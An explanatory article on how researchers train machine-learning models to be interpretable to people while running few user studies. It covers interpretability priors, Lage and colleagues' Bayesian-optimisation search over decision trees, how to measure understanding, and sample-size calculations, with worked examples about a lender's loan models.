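# Training models to be interpretable to people with few user studies

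## Why human interpretability is hard to train for

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer fits to data and that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as "approve" or "refuse". Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how the model turns the input into the output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Interpretability is hard to train for mainly because measuring it requires people. A computer can measure a model's error millions of times on its own, at almost no cost. To learn how well people understand the model, researchers have to run a user study, an experiment that records people's speed, accuracy, choices or performance as they use a model or an explanation. Several lines of research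 try to train models that people find easy to use while running as few of these studies as possible.

### Interpretable to whom, and for what

Take two small models that a lender might use. One is a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in a verdict. Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? If yes, refuse. If no, do the applicant's debts exceed half a year's income? If yes, refuse; otherwise approve. The other model is a formula:

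$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{income}}{\text{debt}} - 2 \times \text{missed payments}, \quad \text{approve if the score exceeds } 2.$$

An applicant who earns 40,000, owes 16,000 and has missed no payments passes under both the tree and the formula. A loan officer using the tree answers two yes-or-no questions. With the formula, she divides 40,000 by 16,000, gets 2.5, subtracts nothing and compares the result with 2. A model's simulatability is how well, or how fast, a reader can work out its output for a given input, and the tree is probably more simulatable here. But if the officer has to tell a refused applicant how far short he fell, she may well prefer the formula, because it gives a single distance from the cut-off.

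Ease of use is also only part of what people mean by "interpretable". Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, separate three qualities. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge. It is more plausible if the user is more likely to accept it as an explanation. If someone flipped the tree's first question, so that it refused everybody who has *not* missed a payment, the tree would be just as comprehensible, but no lender would accept it.

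Readers also differ in which explanations they choose. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants compared four forms of the same models for loans and online fraud: a formula that multiplies features together, and three simplified rules. Nearly everyone understood all four, with 92 to 100% of answers correct on how a given condition affected the prediction. Yet people who worked in finance or risk picked the "directional" rule in 57% of assessments and the point-based rules in 29%, while AI researchers picked the point-based rules in 72% and the directional one in 18%. A test of comprehension alone would not have shown this difference. The time people can give an explanation also depends on the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that a clinician at the bedside has to grasp an explanation quickly, while a scientist with a large dataset may be willing to spend hours on it.

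### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the ways of checking interpretability into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. The lender would give working loan officers the tree or the formula, let them handle actual applications and count how many bad decisions they catch. This gives the most credible evidence because it tests what the lender wants the model for. It also costs the most, since experts are few, busy and expensive to hire. Researchers can shorten the task so that more experts take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask researchers to compare the results against a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help others with the same task.

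Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task. Participants can be laypeople, so they are easier to recruit and cost less. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or work out what change to the input would change the output (counterfactual simulation). For example, if an applicant has an income of 40,000, debts of 25,000 and no missed payments, the correct counterfactual answer is to reduce the debts to 20,000 under the tree and to just below 20,000 under the formula. The study's credibility depends on how much of the real task the simplified version preserves. Even if a student can predict the tree's decision in four seconds, a loan officer might still fail to notice a wrong refusal.

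Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. The researcher chooses a property of the model that a computer can count, such as the number of questions in a decision tree, and reports it as a proxy for interpretability. This costs almost nothing and needs no approval from an ethics board, but its credibility depends on earlier experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate once such experiments have validated the kind of model or penalty being used, though they also allow it for immature methods and for cases where a human experiment would be unethical.

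Much of the field evaluates its methods without testing them on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, of which they counted 128, or 0.7%, that had tested their method on people. The true share is probably higher, because they searched titles and abstracts for "human" or "user" directly before words such as "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Their list did not include "study", so they could easily have missed an abstract that mentions only a "user study". They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated with users. That is still not many for a field whose central claim is about people, and a good number of the 128 papers relied on college students or on two or three domain experts.

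*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes the same problem: proxies give little evidence of whether an explanation is useful, and human evaluation is expensive, hard to scale and hard to reproduce. Its example is the counterfactual explanation, which shows a user what to change to get a different outcome. Researchers often optimise these explanations to alter as few features as possible, but users often cannot act on the resulting advice or do not follow it.

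### Writing interpretability into the objective

Evaluation happens after training. To get an interpretable model *out of* training, interpretability has to enter the objective, the quantity that the algorithm maximises or minimises. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, write it like this:

$$\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \; p(X \mid M)\, p(M)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a family of models, say all decision trees, and $X$ is the data. The term $p(X \mid M)$, the likelihood, is large when model $M$ fits the data well. The term $p(M)$ is the interpretability prior, a weight that each model gets before anyone looks at the data, higher for models that people find easier to use. By Bayes' rule the product is proportional to $p(M \mid X)$, the probability of the model given the data, so the winner is the best compromise between fit and prior. Taking the negative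 logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing the winner:

$$\min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \; \big[-\log p(X \mid M)\big] + \big[-\log p(M)\big]$$

This is the more familiar recipe of error plus a penalty.

The best-known penalty of this kind is L1 sparsity. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. The L1 penalty adds $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$ to the error, where $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. It pushes many weights to exactly zero, so that a model with thirty features may end up using four. Read backwards through the logarithm, this penalty is the prior

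$$p(M) \propto e^{-\lambda \sum_i |w_i|},$$

which statisticians call a Laplace prior on the weights. Anyone who trains with L1 for the sake of interpretability has therefore assumed, usually without saying so, that people find a model easier in precisely the degree to which its weights are small.

The same method works for a tree. Let $n$ be its number of nodes, counting both questions and verdicts, and set $p(M) \propto e^{-\lambda n}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $\log p(M)$ is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ lower for a fifteen-node tree than for the lender's five-node tree. The larger tree is therefore preferred only if it makes the data more than $e^5 \approx 148$ times as probable as the smaller one does.

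Researchers have used many such proxies, including the depth of a tree, the number of coefficients in a scoring formula and the overlap between decision rules. Sparsity is still used for neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists sparse features, sparse weights and sparse attention among the ways to build in interpretability during training. All of these proxies have a functional form, meaning that they can be written as an expression that a computer can evaluate from the model alone.

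Nobody has such an expression for "loan officers find this easy". The lender's tree has five nodes and the formula has three arithmetic operations, but we can't tell from these counts how many nodes are as hard to read as one operation. Proxies can disagree even when both models are trees, since one tree may have fewer nodes and the other fewer distinct features. A user study can show which of those two trees officers read faster, but training needs a value of $p(M)$ for every model that the algorithm might consider. It would also help to know which *change* to a model would raise that value, and timing an officer at twenty seconds doesn't show which branch to cut.

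### Doctors who wanted longer trees

Lage and colleagues support their case against proxies with an example from Lavrac's *Selected techniques for data mining in medicine* (1999), in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. Algorithms that learn trees usually prune them by removing unreliable branches, which makes the tree much shorter and is meant to make it more accurate on new patients. Lavrac reports that physicians frequently disliked pruned trees because the trees used too few parameters and described the patient too poorly.

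Lavrac describes only one case in detail, taken from an earlier report by Ivan Bratko and involving a single specialist in rheumatic diseases. The decision trees had diagnosed more accurately than medical experts in the same domain, but the specialist found many of them "unnatural" and complained that they "didn't tell enough". The researchers explained the pruning and encouraged the specialist to restore some of the missing branches. The larger trees were less accurate, but the specialist preferred them. Physicians in Lavrac's account were also happy with a naive Bayesian classifier, which is far from sparse because it adds up the evidence for and against a diagnosis from all the available features.

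This is thin evidence. It is mostly an anecdote about one expert's taste, and Lavrac gives no measurement of whether the specialist worked faster or better with the larger trees. But a bigger study points the same way. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people about rules that an algorithm had learned in four domains. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the domains people preferred longer ones. People were judging plausibility, so the study doesn't show whether shorter rules are quicker to *apply*. Length could be a decent proxy for interpretability when a clerk has to process a hundred forms, but a bad one when a rheumatologist has to believe the result. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already suggested that domain experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know.

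### What it would cost to ask about every model

The obvious alternative is to drop the proxy and measure $p(M)$ on people for each candidate. The work of Lage and colleagues gives realistic numbers. They trained 500 decision trees for each of several datasets, and their participants answered 8 questions about each tree under study. Seven people took part for one dataset and nine for another; call it eight. Studying every tree would then take

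$$500 \times 8 \times 8 = 32{,}000 \text{ answers},$$

whereas studying only ten of the trees, which is what their search did, takes

$$10 \times 8 \times 8 = 640 \text{ answers}.$$

In a pilot with online workers, Lage and colleagues measured an average of about 31 seconds per answer. At that pace, the full programme takes about 275 hours, or 34 hours for each of the eight participants. The reduced one takes five and a half hours, or about 41 minutes each. They estimated that one run of their search with paid online workers, in groups of the pilot's size (24 to 33 people per model), would cost around \$1,000. They abandoned the plan because the workers' times varied too much. Covering all 500 trees at that rate would cost about \$40,000 to \$50,000 for one dataset and one kind of user, with laypeople rather than loan officers or doctors.

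Five hundred candidates is also a small number. Genetic programming, a search that evolves formulas by recombining and mutating them, could easily score 1,000 formulas in each of 100 generations. At 64 answers per formula, that would require 6.4 million answers.

### Ways of asking less

Practical methods either collect a few human answers about well-chosen models or replace most of the answers with a surrogate, which is any computed stand-in for human judgement. Some surrogates, called proxies, are picked by hand.

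Lage and colleagues first build a candidate set of trained models that are all accurate enough, then use a handful of user studies to look for the most interpretable one. Another option is to survey people once and fit a score to their answers, which can then replace the proxy in training. The main example is *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020). In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021), the user gives feedback while the model is still evolving, so that the score fits that user. A language model can also simulate a reader during training, as in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), where the prompt contains a question and the original model's written reasoning and answer. Researchers have also tried using simulated participants to compare finished explanations. Chen,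 Johnson and colleagues trained small algorithmic agents to do this in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), and Kenny and colleagues prompt language models that can also read images.

Methods that repeatedly question people often use active learning, which means choosing each question so that its answer is as informative as possible. This can reduce the number of user studies needed. As an idealised example, suppose the lender sorts 500 trees by length and wants the longest one that officers can apply within thirty seconds. Assume also that reading time always rises with length. Studying the 250th tree halves the search, because if officers are too slow on it, they will also be too slow on every longer tree. Each later study tests the middle of the remaining trees. Nine studies are enough to find the boundary, because $2^9 = 512$, which is more than 500.

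Real reading times do not follow length so neatly, or length would be a perfect proxy. Active learning can work by assuming only that similar models will get similar results from people. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value together with its uncertainty, uses the finished studies to predict results for untested models. Which model to study next depends on the aim. A researcher who wants a score that holds across the whole set should pick the model with the most uncertain prediction. One who wants only the best model, as Lage and colleagues do, should favour models that already look good or are uncertain enough that they might be very good, and can ignore those that are almost certainly poor.

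Either way, the number of user studies saved depends on how the algorithm measures similarity. It might treat two trees as nearly identical because they contain the same questions in a different order, even though officers take much longer to use one of them. Each study of one tree then produces a wrong prediction for the other, and choosing more carefully what to ask users next does not fix that.

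## Choosing what to measure in people and how many to ask

An algorithm that learns from user studies will favour models that score well in them, so the choice of measurement determines what kind of model it produces. Researchers can time people as they work out a model's output, count how many outputs they get right, ask which of two models they prefer, or score how well they do the real job with the model's help. Which of two models ranks higher can change with the measurement.

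### Timing a simulated prediction

In this task, the participant sees a model and an input and submits the output they think the model gives, while software records how long they take. For example, a loan officer would use a decision tree and an applicant's figures to work out the tree's output, then click "approve" or "refuse". This is one of the cheaper measurements because experimenters don't need to know whether the applicant later repaid, and laypeople can take part. Lage and colleagues used it in their search among decision trees.

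In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured what slows readers down. They asked people to check an imaginary system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they knew about food or drugs. Each participant saw some facts about an alien, a set of rules and a recommendation, and decided whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Of 600 recruits, 452 passed the practice questions. Each extra line of rules added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, and each extra appearance of the same conditions added a little over two. Newly defined concepts slowed people most, adding 4.6 to 8.4 seconds each. For example, one rule might define "coughing" or "checking the news" as "windy", and a later rule would then use "windy" as a condition.

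Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran a larger version with 900 recruits and kept 367 of them. They added forward and counterfactual simulation to the checking task. A new concept now added about six seconds to response times and an extra line about one second, while repeated conditions had no statistically significant effect. The order of difficulty was much the same for all three tasks, though counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation.

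In both studies, to the designers' surprise, people were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled a concept out wherever it was needed than when the rules defined it once and then used its name. Programmers would normally define the concept once, and so would an algorithm that tries to keep each line short. By the 2019 figures, a reader spends as long on one new concept as on five or six extra lines, so a proxy that counts only lines will misjudge rule sets that define many terms. The exact times are less dependable, because the time added by each line differed threefold between the studies and the researchers wrote the rules by hand.

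Timing also covers only the inputs that people see. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) notes that simulation tasks generally do not present "the whole truth" of a model at once. If a lender's tree has a complicated branch for self-employed applicants and none of the eight test applicants is self-employed, the tree will look easier to follow than it is.

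### Counting correct answers

Researchers also need to record accuracy, because otherwise they can't tell a participant who guesses quickly from one who reads quickly. They can do this in the same session at no extra cost. But each answer is only right or wrong, which gives less information than a time, and accuracy may barely change with difficulty. In both alien studies, the additions that slowed readers by many seconds had little effect on the number of correct answers. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded those who failed the practice questions, so any extra difficulty probably made participants slower rather than less accurate.

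In other conditions it shows up as mistakes. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 participants simulate models and answer "what if" questions about small changes to the input. Participants were less accurate when the model took more operations to run. An algorithm that receives only one of the two measurements could therefore miss a real difference between models, depending on how the instructions led people to balance speed and care.

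People can also predict a model correctly for the wrong reason. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (MIT News, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* led by Eoin Kenny, also the first author of *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. His team added a module called CW-Net to a self-driving car's path-planning software. CW-Net translates the software's internal reasoning into concepts such as "close to cyclist", has the final planning stage use them, and shows them to the person in the car.

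On a private track, the test car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed the car had detected him. The explanations showed that the planning software had missed the cyclist and planned a path that would have hit him. The car stopped only because a separate emergency brake took over. The driver would have correctly predicted every stop while misunderstanding why the car stopped. Researchers can detect this misunderstanding only by testing situations where the true and false explanations lead to different predictions.

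With the explanations, safety drivers predicted the car's behavior better in surprising situations. So did non-experts in larger online studies that used driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. MIT News calls the online improvement significant but doesn't give its size. Simulation accuracy is sensible to measure here because a safety driver has to anticipate the car to know when to take over, but a loan officer seldom needs to predict the model's output because the screen displays it.

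### Asking which model people prefer

Methods that question users during training tend to ask for preferences, because a preference question takes a few seconds and the researcher doesn't need a correct answer to check the response against. The participant picks one of two models or explanations, or rates each on a scale.

Preferences sometimes agree with performance. In the 2019 study by Lage and colleagues, participants rated explanations that took them longer as harder to use. The researchers warn that online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, which gave these participants a financial incentive to prefer fast explanations. A salaried officer who must defend a refusal might not have that incentive.

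What people say about a model can also differ from how they use it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked participants how confident they were in a model's predictions. Those who could see a simple formula were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, than those given a complex model with its workings hidden. But they did not follow the predictions any more closely, and the difference in confidence was no longer significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

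### Scoring the real task

The measurement closest to what a lender wants is the quality of the officer's decisions when she works with the model. To score them, researchers need cases with known outcomes, participants who can do the job, and usually a comparison group that works without the model. Much of the score also depends on the participant's skill, which adds noise.

Which score to use depends on the purpose. Kenny and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which 70 healthcare professionals each used one of three dashboards to correct a model's training data. The score was the model's accuracy after retraining. People whose dashboard covered both the data and the model's reasoning did better than people who saw only one.

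For advice to refused applicants, Kenny and colleagues propose a measure that rewards an explanation only if people act on it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Follows} \times \text{Benefit}\big]$$

"Follows" is 1 if the applicant takes the advice and 0 if not, "Benefit" is what the applicant gains by taking it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over applicants. Suppose one piece of advice is worth 1,000 to anyone who takes it but only 20% do, while another is worth 500 and 60% take it. The second scores higher, 300 to 200, even if applicants understand both perfectly.

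A real-task score gives the algorithm little information about why a model did badly. The officer may have misread the tree, or read it correctly and trusted it too much. Recording simulation times alongside the decisions may therefore be worthwhile.

### Two experiments in which the measurements disagree

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In their main design, each participant used a model with either two or eight features, with its formula either shown or hidden. All participants saw the same predictions. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

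In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's output. An algorithm that optimises simulatability would have chosen this version. On ordinary apartments, these people would have done better on average by accepting the model's predictions, yet they followed it no more closely than people given the eight-feature model with its formula hidden.

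The ranking reversed when the model made a large mistake. Both models added \$350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who could not, which made their own estimates worse. The invented apartment had no true price to compare with, but on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw a formula also missed the selling price by more. A repeat with 750 new participants and prices at typical American levels gave much the same results.

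The two later experiments suggest that people were overlooking the odd layout because the formula gave them too much to read. When participants first priced every apartment without the model, those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than before. When a line of text pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. So a model's score for error detection depends partly on what else is on the screen. A lender who compares models without warnings and then deploys one with warnings may have chosen the wrong model.

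Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) directly compared simulation with real decisions in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. (Their "proxy task" is a simplified task for people, unlike the computed proxies described earlier.) Participants saw 24 photographs of meals with explanations from a simulated AI, which judged whether each meal's fat content was above a given percentage and was right 75% of the time. Some explanations showed four similar meals as examples, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

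In the simulation study, 183 people predicted the AI's verdict. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation gave examples or listed ingredients, and 62% preferred the examples. In the decision study, participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's recommendation on screen. 65 people saw both kinds of explanation, and 63% preferred the ingredient lists. When the AI was wrong, however, they answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and 48% with ingredient lists.

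Selecting explanations by simulation accuracy would have produced a tie, and selecting them by people's preference after real decisions would have favored the ones that left people more exposed to the AI's errors. The preference in the decision study was barely statistically significant and came from only 65 people, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both studies and got the same main results.

They suggest the reason is effort, since people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's verdict, but can skip it and accept the recommendation when deciding about a meal. They also watched 11 people make the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of those preferred the examples, as in the simulation study. Having to talk probably made them pay closer attention, so interviewing users during a study may change the behaviour being measured.

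The lender could reasonably use a quick measurement during the search, after first checking it on a few very different models. If the trees that officers simulate faster also help them catch more bad loans, simulation time may be a good enough measure for the remaining models. If the two measures rank the trees differently, a more efficient search won't help, because it would still favor the wrong tree. In either case, the lender should test the final choice on the real task.

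### How many people one comparison takes

Lage and colleagues first tried to collect their simulation times on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Appendix D of their 2018 paper describes a pilot with two decision trees. The average path from the top question to a verdict was of medium length in one tree and long in the other. Each worker saw one tree, answered 16 questions with a 30-second break halfway, and earned \$2. The researchers excluded people who failed the practice questions or who spent less than five seconds or more than five minutes on any question.

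That left 33 responses for the medium tree and 24 for the long one. The mean times were 31.62 and 30.94 seconds, with standard errors of about 3.0 and 2.3 seconds. (A standard error is the typical amount a mean would vary if the researchers repeated the study with new people.) The tree with longer paths was 0.7 seconds faster by the mean but about 3.5 seconds slower by the median. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in means runs from the long tree being roughly eight seconds faster to the medium one being seven seconds faster, so the pilot did not show which was easier. The full search, at around \$1,000, would have left most comparisons just as unclear.

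The same figures show how many people would have been enough. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. If each person's average time counts as one observation, the standard deviations are

$$3.01 \times \sqrt{33} \approx 17.3 \text{ s} \quad\text{and}\quad 2.28 \times \sqrt{24} \approx 11.2 \text{ s},$$

or about 15 seconds when pooled. Suppose the lender wants to detect a difference of 3 seconds, a tenth of the average time. In a between-subjects design, where each person sees only one model, the number of people needed per model is

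$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times 15^2}{3^2} = 392.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Comparing two models takes 784 people, who would cost \$1,568 at the pilot's rate before any marketplace fees. If people failed the practice questions at the same rate as in the 2019 alien study and were excluded, the lender would have to recruit about 1,900.

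Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a small pilot and chose the smallest difference between groups worth detecting, which was \$50,000 in how far people's predictions were from the model's. From this they settled on about 250 people for each of five groups. At \$2.50 per person, payments came to a little over \$3,000.

A search algorithm can work with fewer people, because it only has to pick good models and doesn't have to prove each choice. With 30 people per model and a true difference of 3 seconds, the model that people are faster with has the lower average time in about 78% of studies, although the difference is statistically significant in only about 12%. An algorithm can make progress with results this noisy if it combines many of them. But claiming afterwards that people really are faster with the selected model requires the larger sample.

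### Asking the same people about both models

Much of the 15-second spread probably comes from the readers, since some people are slow with any tree. A within-subjects design removes this part by showing both models to each person and analysing the difference between the two times. The number of people becomes

$$n = \frac{2\,(1-\rho)\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between people's times on the two models. With $\rho = 0.8$, the 3-second difference takes about 78 people in total, a tenth of the 784. The correlation is an assumption, because each worker in the pilot saw only one tree. The table gives the total number of people for two models, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds throughout.

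| Difference to detect | Between subjects | Within subjects, correlation 0.5 | Within subjects, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 784 | 196 | 78 |
| 5 s | 282 | 71 | 28 |
| 10 s | 71 | 18 | 7 |

The formula slightly underestimates how many people are needed when groups are very small, so the 7 in the last row should be 9 or 10. A lender with ten willing officers could still detect large differences between trees, but would be very unlikely to detect small ones.

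Longer quizzes help much more in a within-subjects design than in a between-subjects one. Suppose people differ only in their general speed, and the rest of the spread is random variation from question to question. Doubling the quiz from 16 to 32 questions halves this random part. The within-subjects study then needs 39 people instead of 78, but the between-subjects study still needs 353 per model, because extra questions don't reduce the differences in speed between people.

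The most awkward problem with repeated testing is practice. People get faster as they get used to the task, so whichever model comes later has an advantage. In an ordinary experiment, researchers can balance this out by showing half the participants one model first and half the other. A search algorithm can't do this, because it chooses each model based on the answers to the previous ones. Times could then fall from one round to the next through practice alone, even if the algorithm weren't finding better models.

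To check whether practice makes people faster, Lage and colleagues had one user take the same quiz ten times. The mean time fell by around 2 seconds between the first quiz and the last, which was small compared with the differences they saw between models. A drop that size would be a serious problem in a study meant to detect a 3-second difference. One user is also weak evidence. A safer check is to bring back an early model at the end of the study and see whether people have become faster on it.

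Some learning cannot be undone. Once the safety driver knows that the emergency brake stops the car for cyclists, nobody can test how well he predicts the car's behavior without that explanation. Fatigue has the opposite effect to practice, because tired participants slow down or start to guess. Longer quizzes need fewer participants but make fatigue worse.

A within-subjects search also needs people who will come back for every round. Lage and colleagues thought it would be too hard to keep contacting the same online workers, so they recruited small groups of machine-learning graduate students and postdocs. Response times varied much less, but with so few people the differences between models were not statistically significant. These participants probably also read decision trees more easily than most of the public, so their times may not predict those of loan officers. Lage and colleagues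 recommend running such studies with the people who will use the model, because they got lower variance from a small group that stayed for the whole run and because the eventual task matters in defining interpretability. They also expect real users to know the task better and to be more patient.

Researchers can also combine the two designs. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, had 213 people adjust the settings of a virtual egg cooker on the advice of an optimisation program. Each person worked both without explanations and with explanations in one of three formats: a bar chart, rules or text. Explanations raised the success rate and reduced the number of attempts without making the task feel more demanding, and their format made no difference.

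The evidence on explanations versus none is stronger than the evidence on formats, because each person was tested both with and without explanations, while each format had only about 71 people if the groups were equal. With groups of that size, a comparison of two formats has 80% power only for differences of about half a standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for one format. The comparison within people can detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation if scores with and without explanations correlate at 0.5.

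## Searching among accurate models with a handful of user studies

Lage and colleagues' search starts with a set of accurate candidate models. Each user study tests one model, and a Gaussian process then picks the next one to test. Machine-learning engineers often use this kind of search, called Bayesian optimisation, to tune the settings of a neural network, where each test takes a lot of computation because the network has to be trained again.

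### Building the candidate set

Lage and colleagues drew the training settings of their 500 trees per dataset at random to get a varied candidate set. To encourage simple trees, they limited the depth to between one and seven questions and required each leaf (a final verdict) to cover at least 1, 10 or 100 training examples. They also varied how many features the algorithm could consider at each question, and whether it took the best question or a random one. They then trimmed leaves as long as accuracy did not fall on the validation data (examples held back from training).

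A tree stays in the set only if its accuracy exceeds a threshold. To express this in the objective $p(X \mid M)\,p(M)$, they define the likelihood as

$$p(X \mid M) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-C \,\times\, \text{SILF}(1 - \text{accuracy})},$$

where $Z$ is a constant, $C$ sets how heavily errors count, and SILF is the soft insensitive loss function. For an error rate $y$,

$$\text{SILF}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y \le (1-\beta)\epsilon \\[4pt] \dfrac{(y-(1-\beta)\epsilon)^2}{4\beta\epsilon} & \text{if } (1-\beta)\epsilon \le y \le (1+\beta)\epsilon \\[4pt] y - \epsilon & \text{if } y \ge (1+\beta)\epsilon. \end{cases}$$

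With $\epsilon = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the loss is zero for error rates up to 20%, then rises to 0.0125 at 25% and 0.10 at 35%.

The flat stretch of the likelihood matters most. An ordinary likelihood would favor a tree with 83% accuracy over one with 81% before anybody had read either. Here both trees get the same likelihood, so within the candidate set the product of likelihood and prior depends only on the prior $p(M)$, and the task becomes finding the tree that people use most easily.

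The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability therefore depends on where the researcher sets the threshold. In the census dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than \$50,000 a year, trees could reach 83% accuracy and the threshold was 80%. In the mushroom dataset, trees could separate edible from poisonous mushrooms perfectly, but the threshold was 95%. A tree that misjudges one mushroom in twenty passes this threshold just as a perfect tree does, so the method could choose it because people read it two seconds faster. Lage and colleagues point out that researchers can replace accuracy with any other measure of quality, such as one that penalises calling a poisonous mushroom edible. They report no accuracy on a separate test set, so anyone who uses the method should check the chosen model on fresh data.

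### Turning response times into a prior

For each input $x$, the human-interpretability score is

$$\text{HIS}(x, M) = \max\big(0,\; \text{max-RT} - \text{mean-RT}(x, M)\big).$$

Mean-RT is the average time people take to predict the output of model $M$ for $x$. Max-RT is a cap, set high enough to include every genuine answer. The interpretability prior is the average score over inputs drawn from the data:

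$$p(M) \propto \int \text{HIS}(x, M)\, p(x)\, dx \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{HIS}(x_n, M).$$

Suppose the cap is 60 seconds and loan officers average 10, 20 and 30 seconds on three applicants. The scores are 50, 40 and 30, so the tree's score is their average, 40. If the officers had averaged 75 seconds on the third applicant, that score would be 0 and the tree's would be 30.

People answered questions about the same inputs for every tree, so no tree could look bad just because its inputs were harder. The score is based on response time, and wrong answers do not lower it. This probably did little harm in these studies because accuracy was always above 85%. Lage and colleagues mention error detection and joint decision-making as possible replacements for response time.

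### Choosing the next tree to study

After each study, the Gaussian process gives every unstudied tree a predicted response time $\mu(M)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(M)$. People next study the tree with the lowest bound:

$$M_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{M} \big[\mu(M) - \kappa\,\sigma(M)\big].$$

The bound is an optimistic guess at how fast the tree could be. The constant $\kappa$ sets how optimistic the guess is, and Lage and colleagues found that $\kappa = 1$ worked well.

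As an invented example, imagine five trees at positions 0 to 4 on a line, with similar trees close together. Officers averaged 14 seconds on the tree at position 0 and 8 seconds on the one at position 2. Before any study, the lender expected about 11 seconds for any tree, with a standard deviation of 3. The similarity of two trees at distance $d$ follows a radial basis function (RBF),

$$k(d) = e^{-d^2 / 2\ell^2},$$

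with length $\ell = 1$. Trees one step apart then have a correlation of 0.61, and trees two steps apart 0.14.

The prediction for an unstudied tree is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the surprises so far, which are $14 - 11 = +3$ and $8 - 11 = -3$. For position 1, both weights are 0.534, so the surprises cancel:

$$\mu(1) = 11 + 0.534 \times 3 - 0.534 \times 3 = 11.$$

Position 3 is close to the fast tree and far from the slow one. Its weights are $-0.072$ for position 0 and $0.616$ for position 2:

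$$\mu(3) = 11 - 0.072 \times 3 - 0.616 \times 3 \approx 8.9.$$

The same weights give the uncertainty. The variance $\sigma^2$ is the prior variance, 9, times one minus the weighted sum of the correlations. At position 3 this is $9 \times (1 - 0.373) \approx 5.6$, so $\sigma \approx 2.4$. The table shows all three unstudied trees, with bounds calculated before rounding.

| Tree | Predicted time | Uncertainty | Bound with $\kappa = 1$ |
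|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 11.0 s | 1.8 s | 9.2 s |
| Position 3 | 8.9 s | 2.4 s | 6.6 s |
| Position 4 | 10.5 s | 3.0 s | 7.6 s |

The officers therefore study position 3 next. Position 1 is the least attractive because it lies between a slow tree and a fast one, and the Gaussian process predicts with fairly little uncertainty that it is average. With $\kappa = 3$, the officers would study position 4 instead, where the prediction is very uncertain. If position 3 takes 9 seconds, the lender adds that result and recalculates. Position 4 then comes next, with a bound of 8.4 seconds against 9.4 for position 1.

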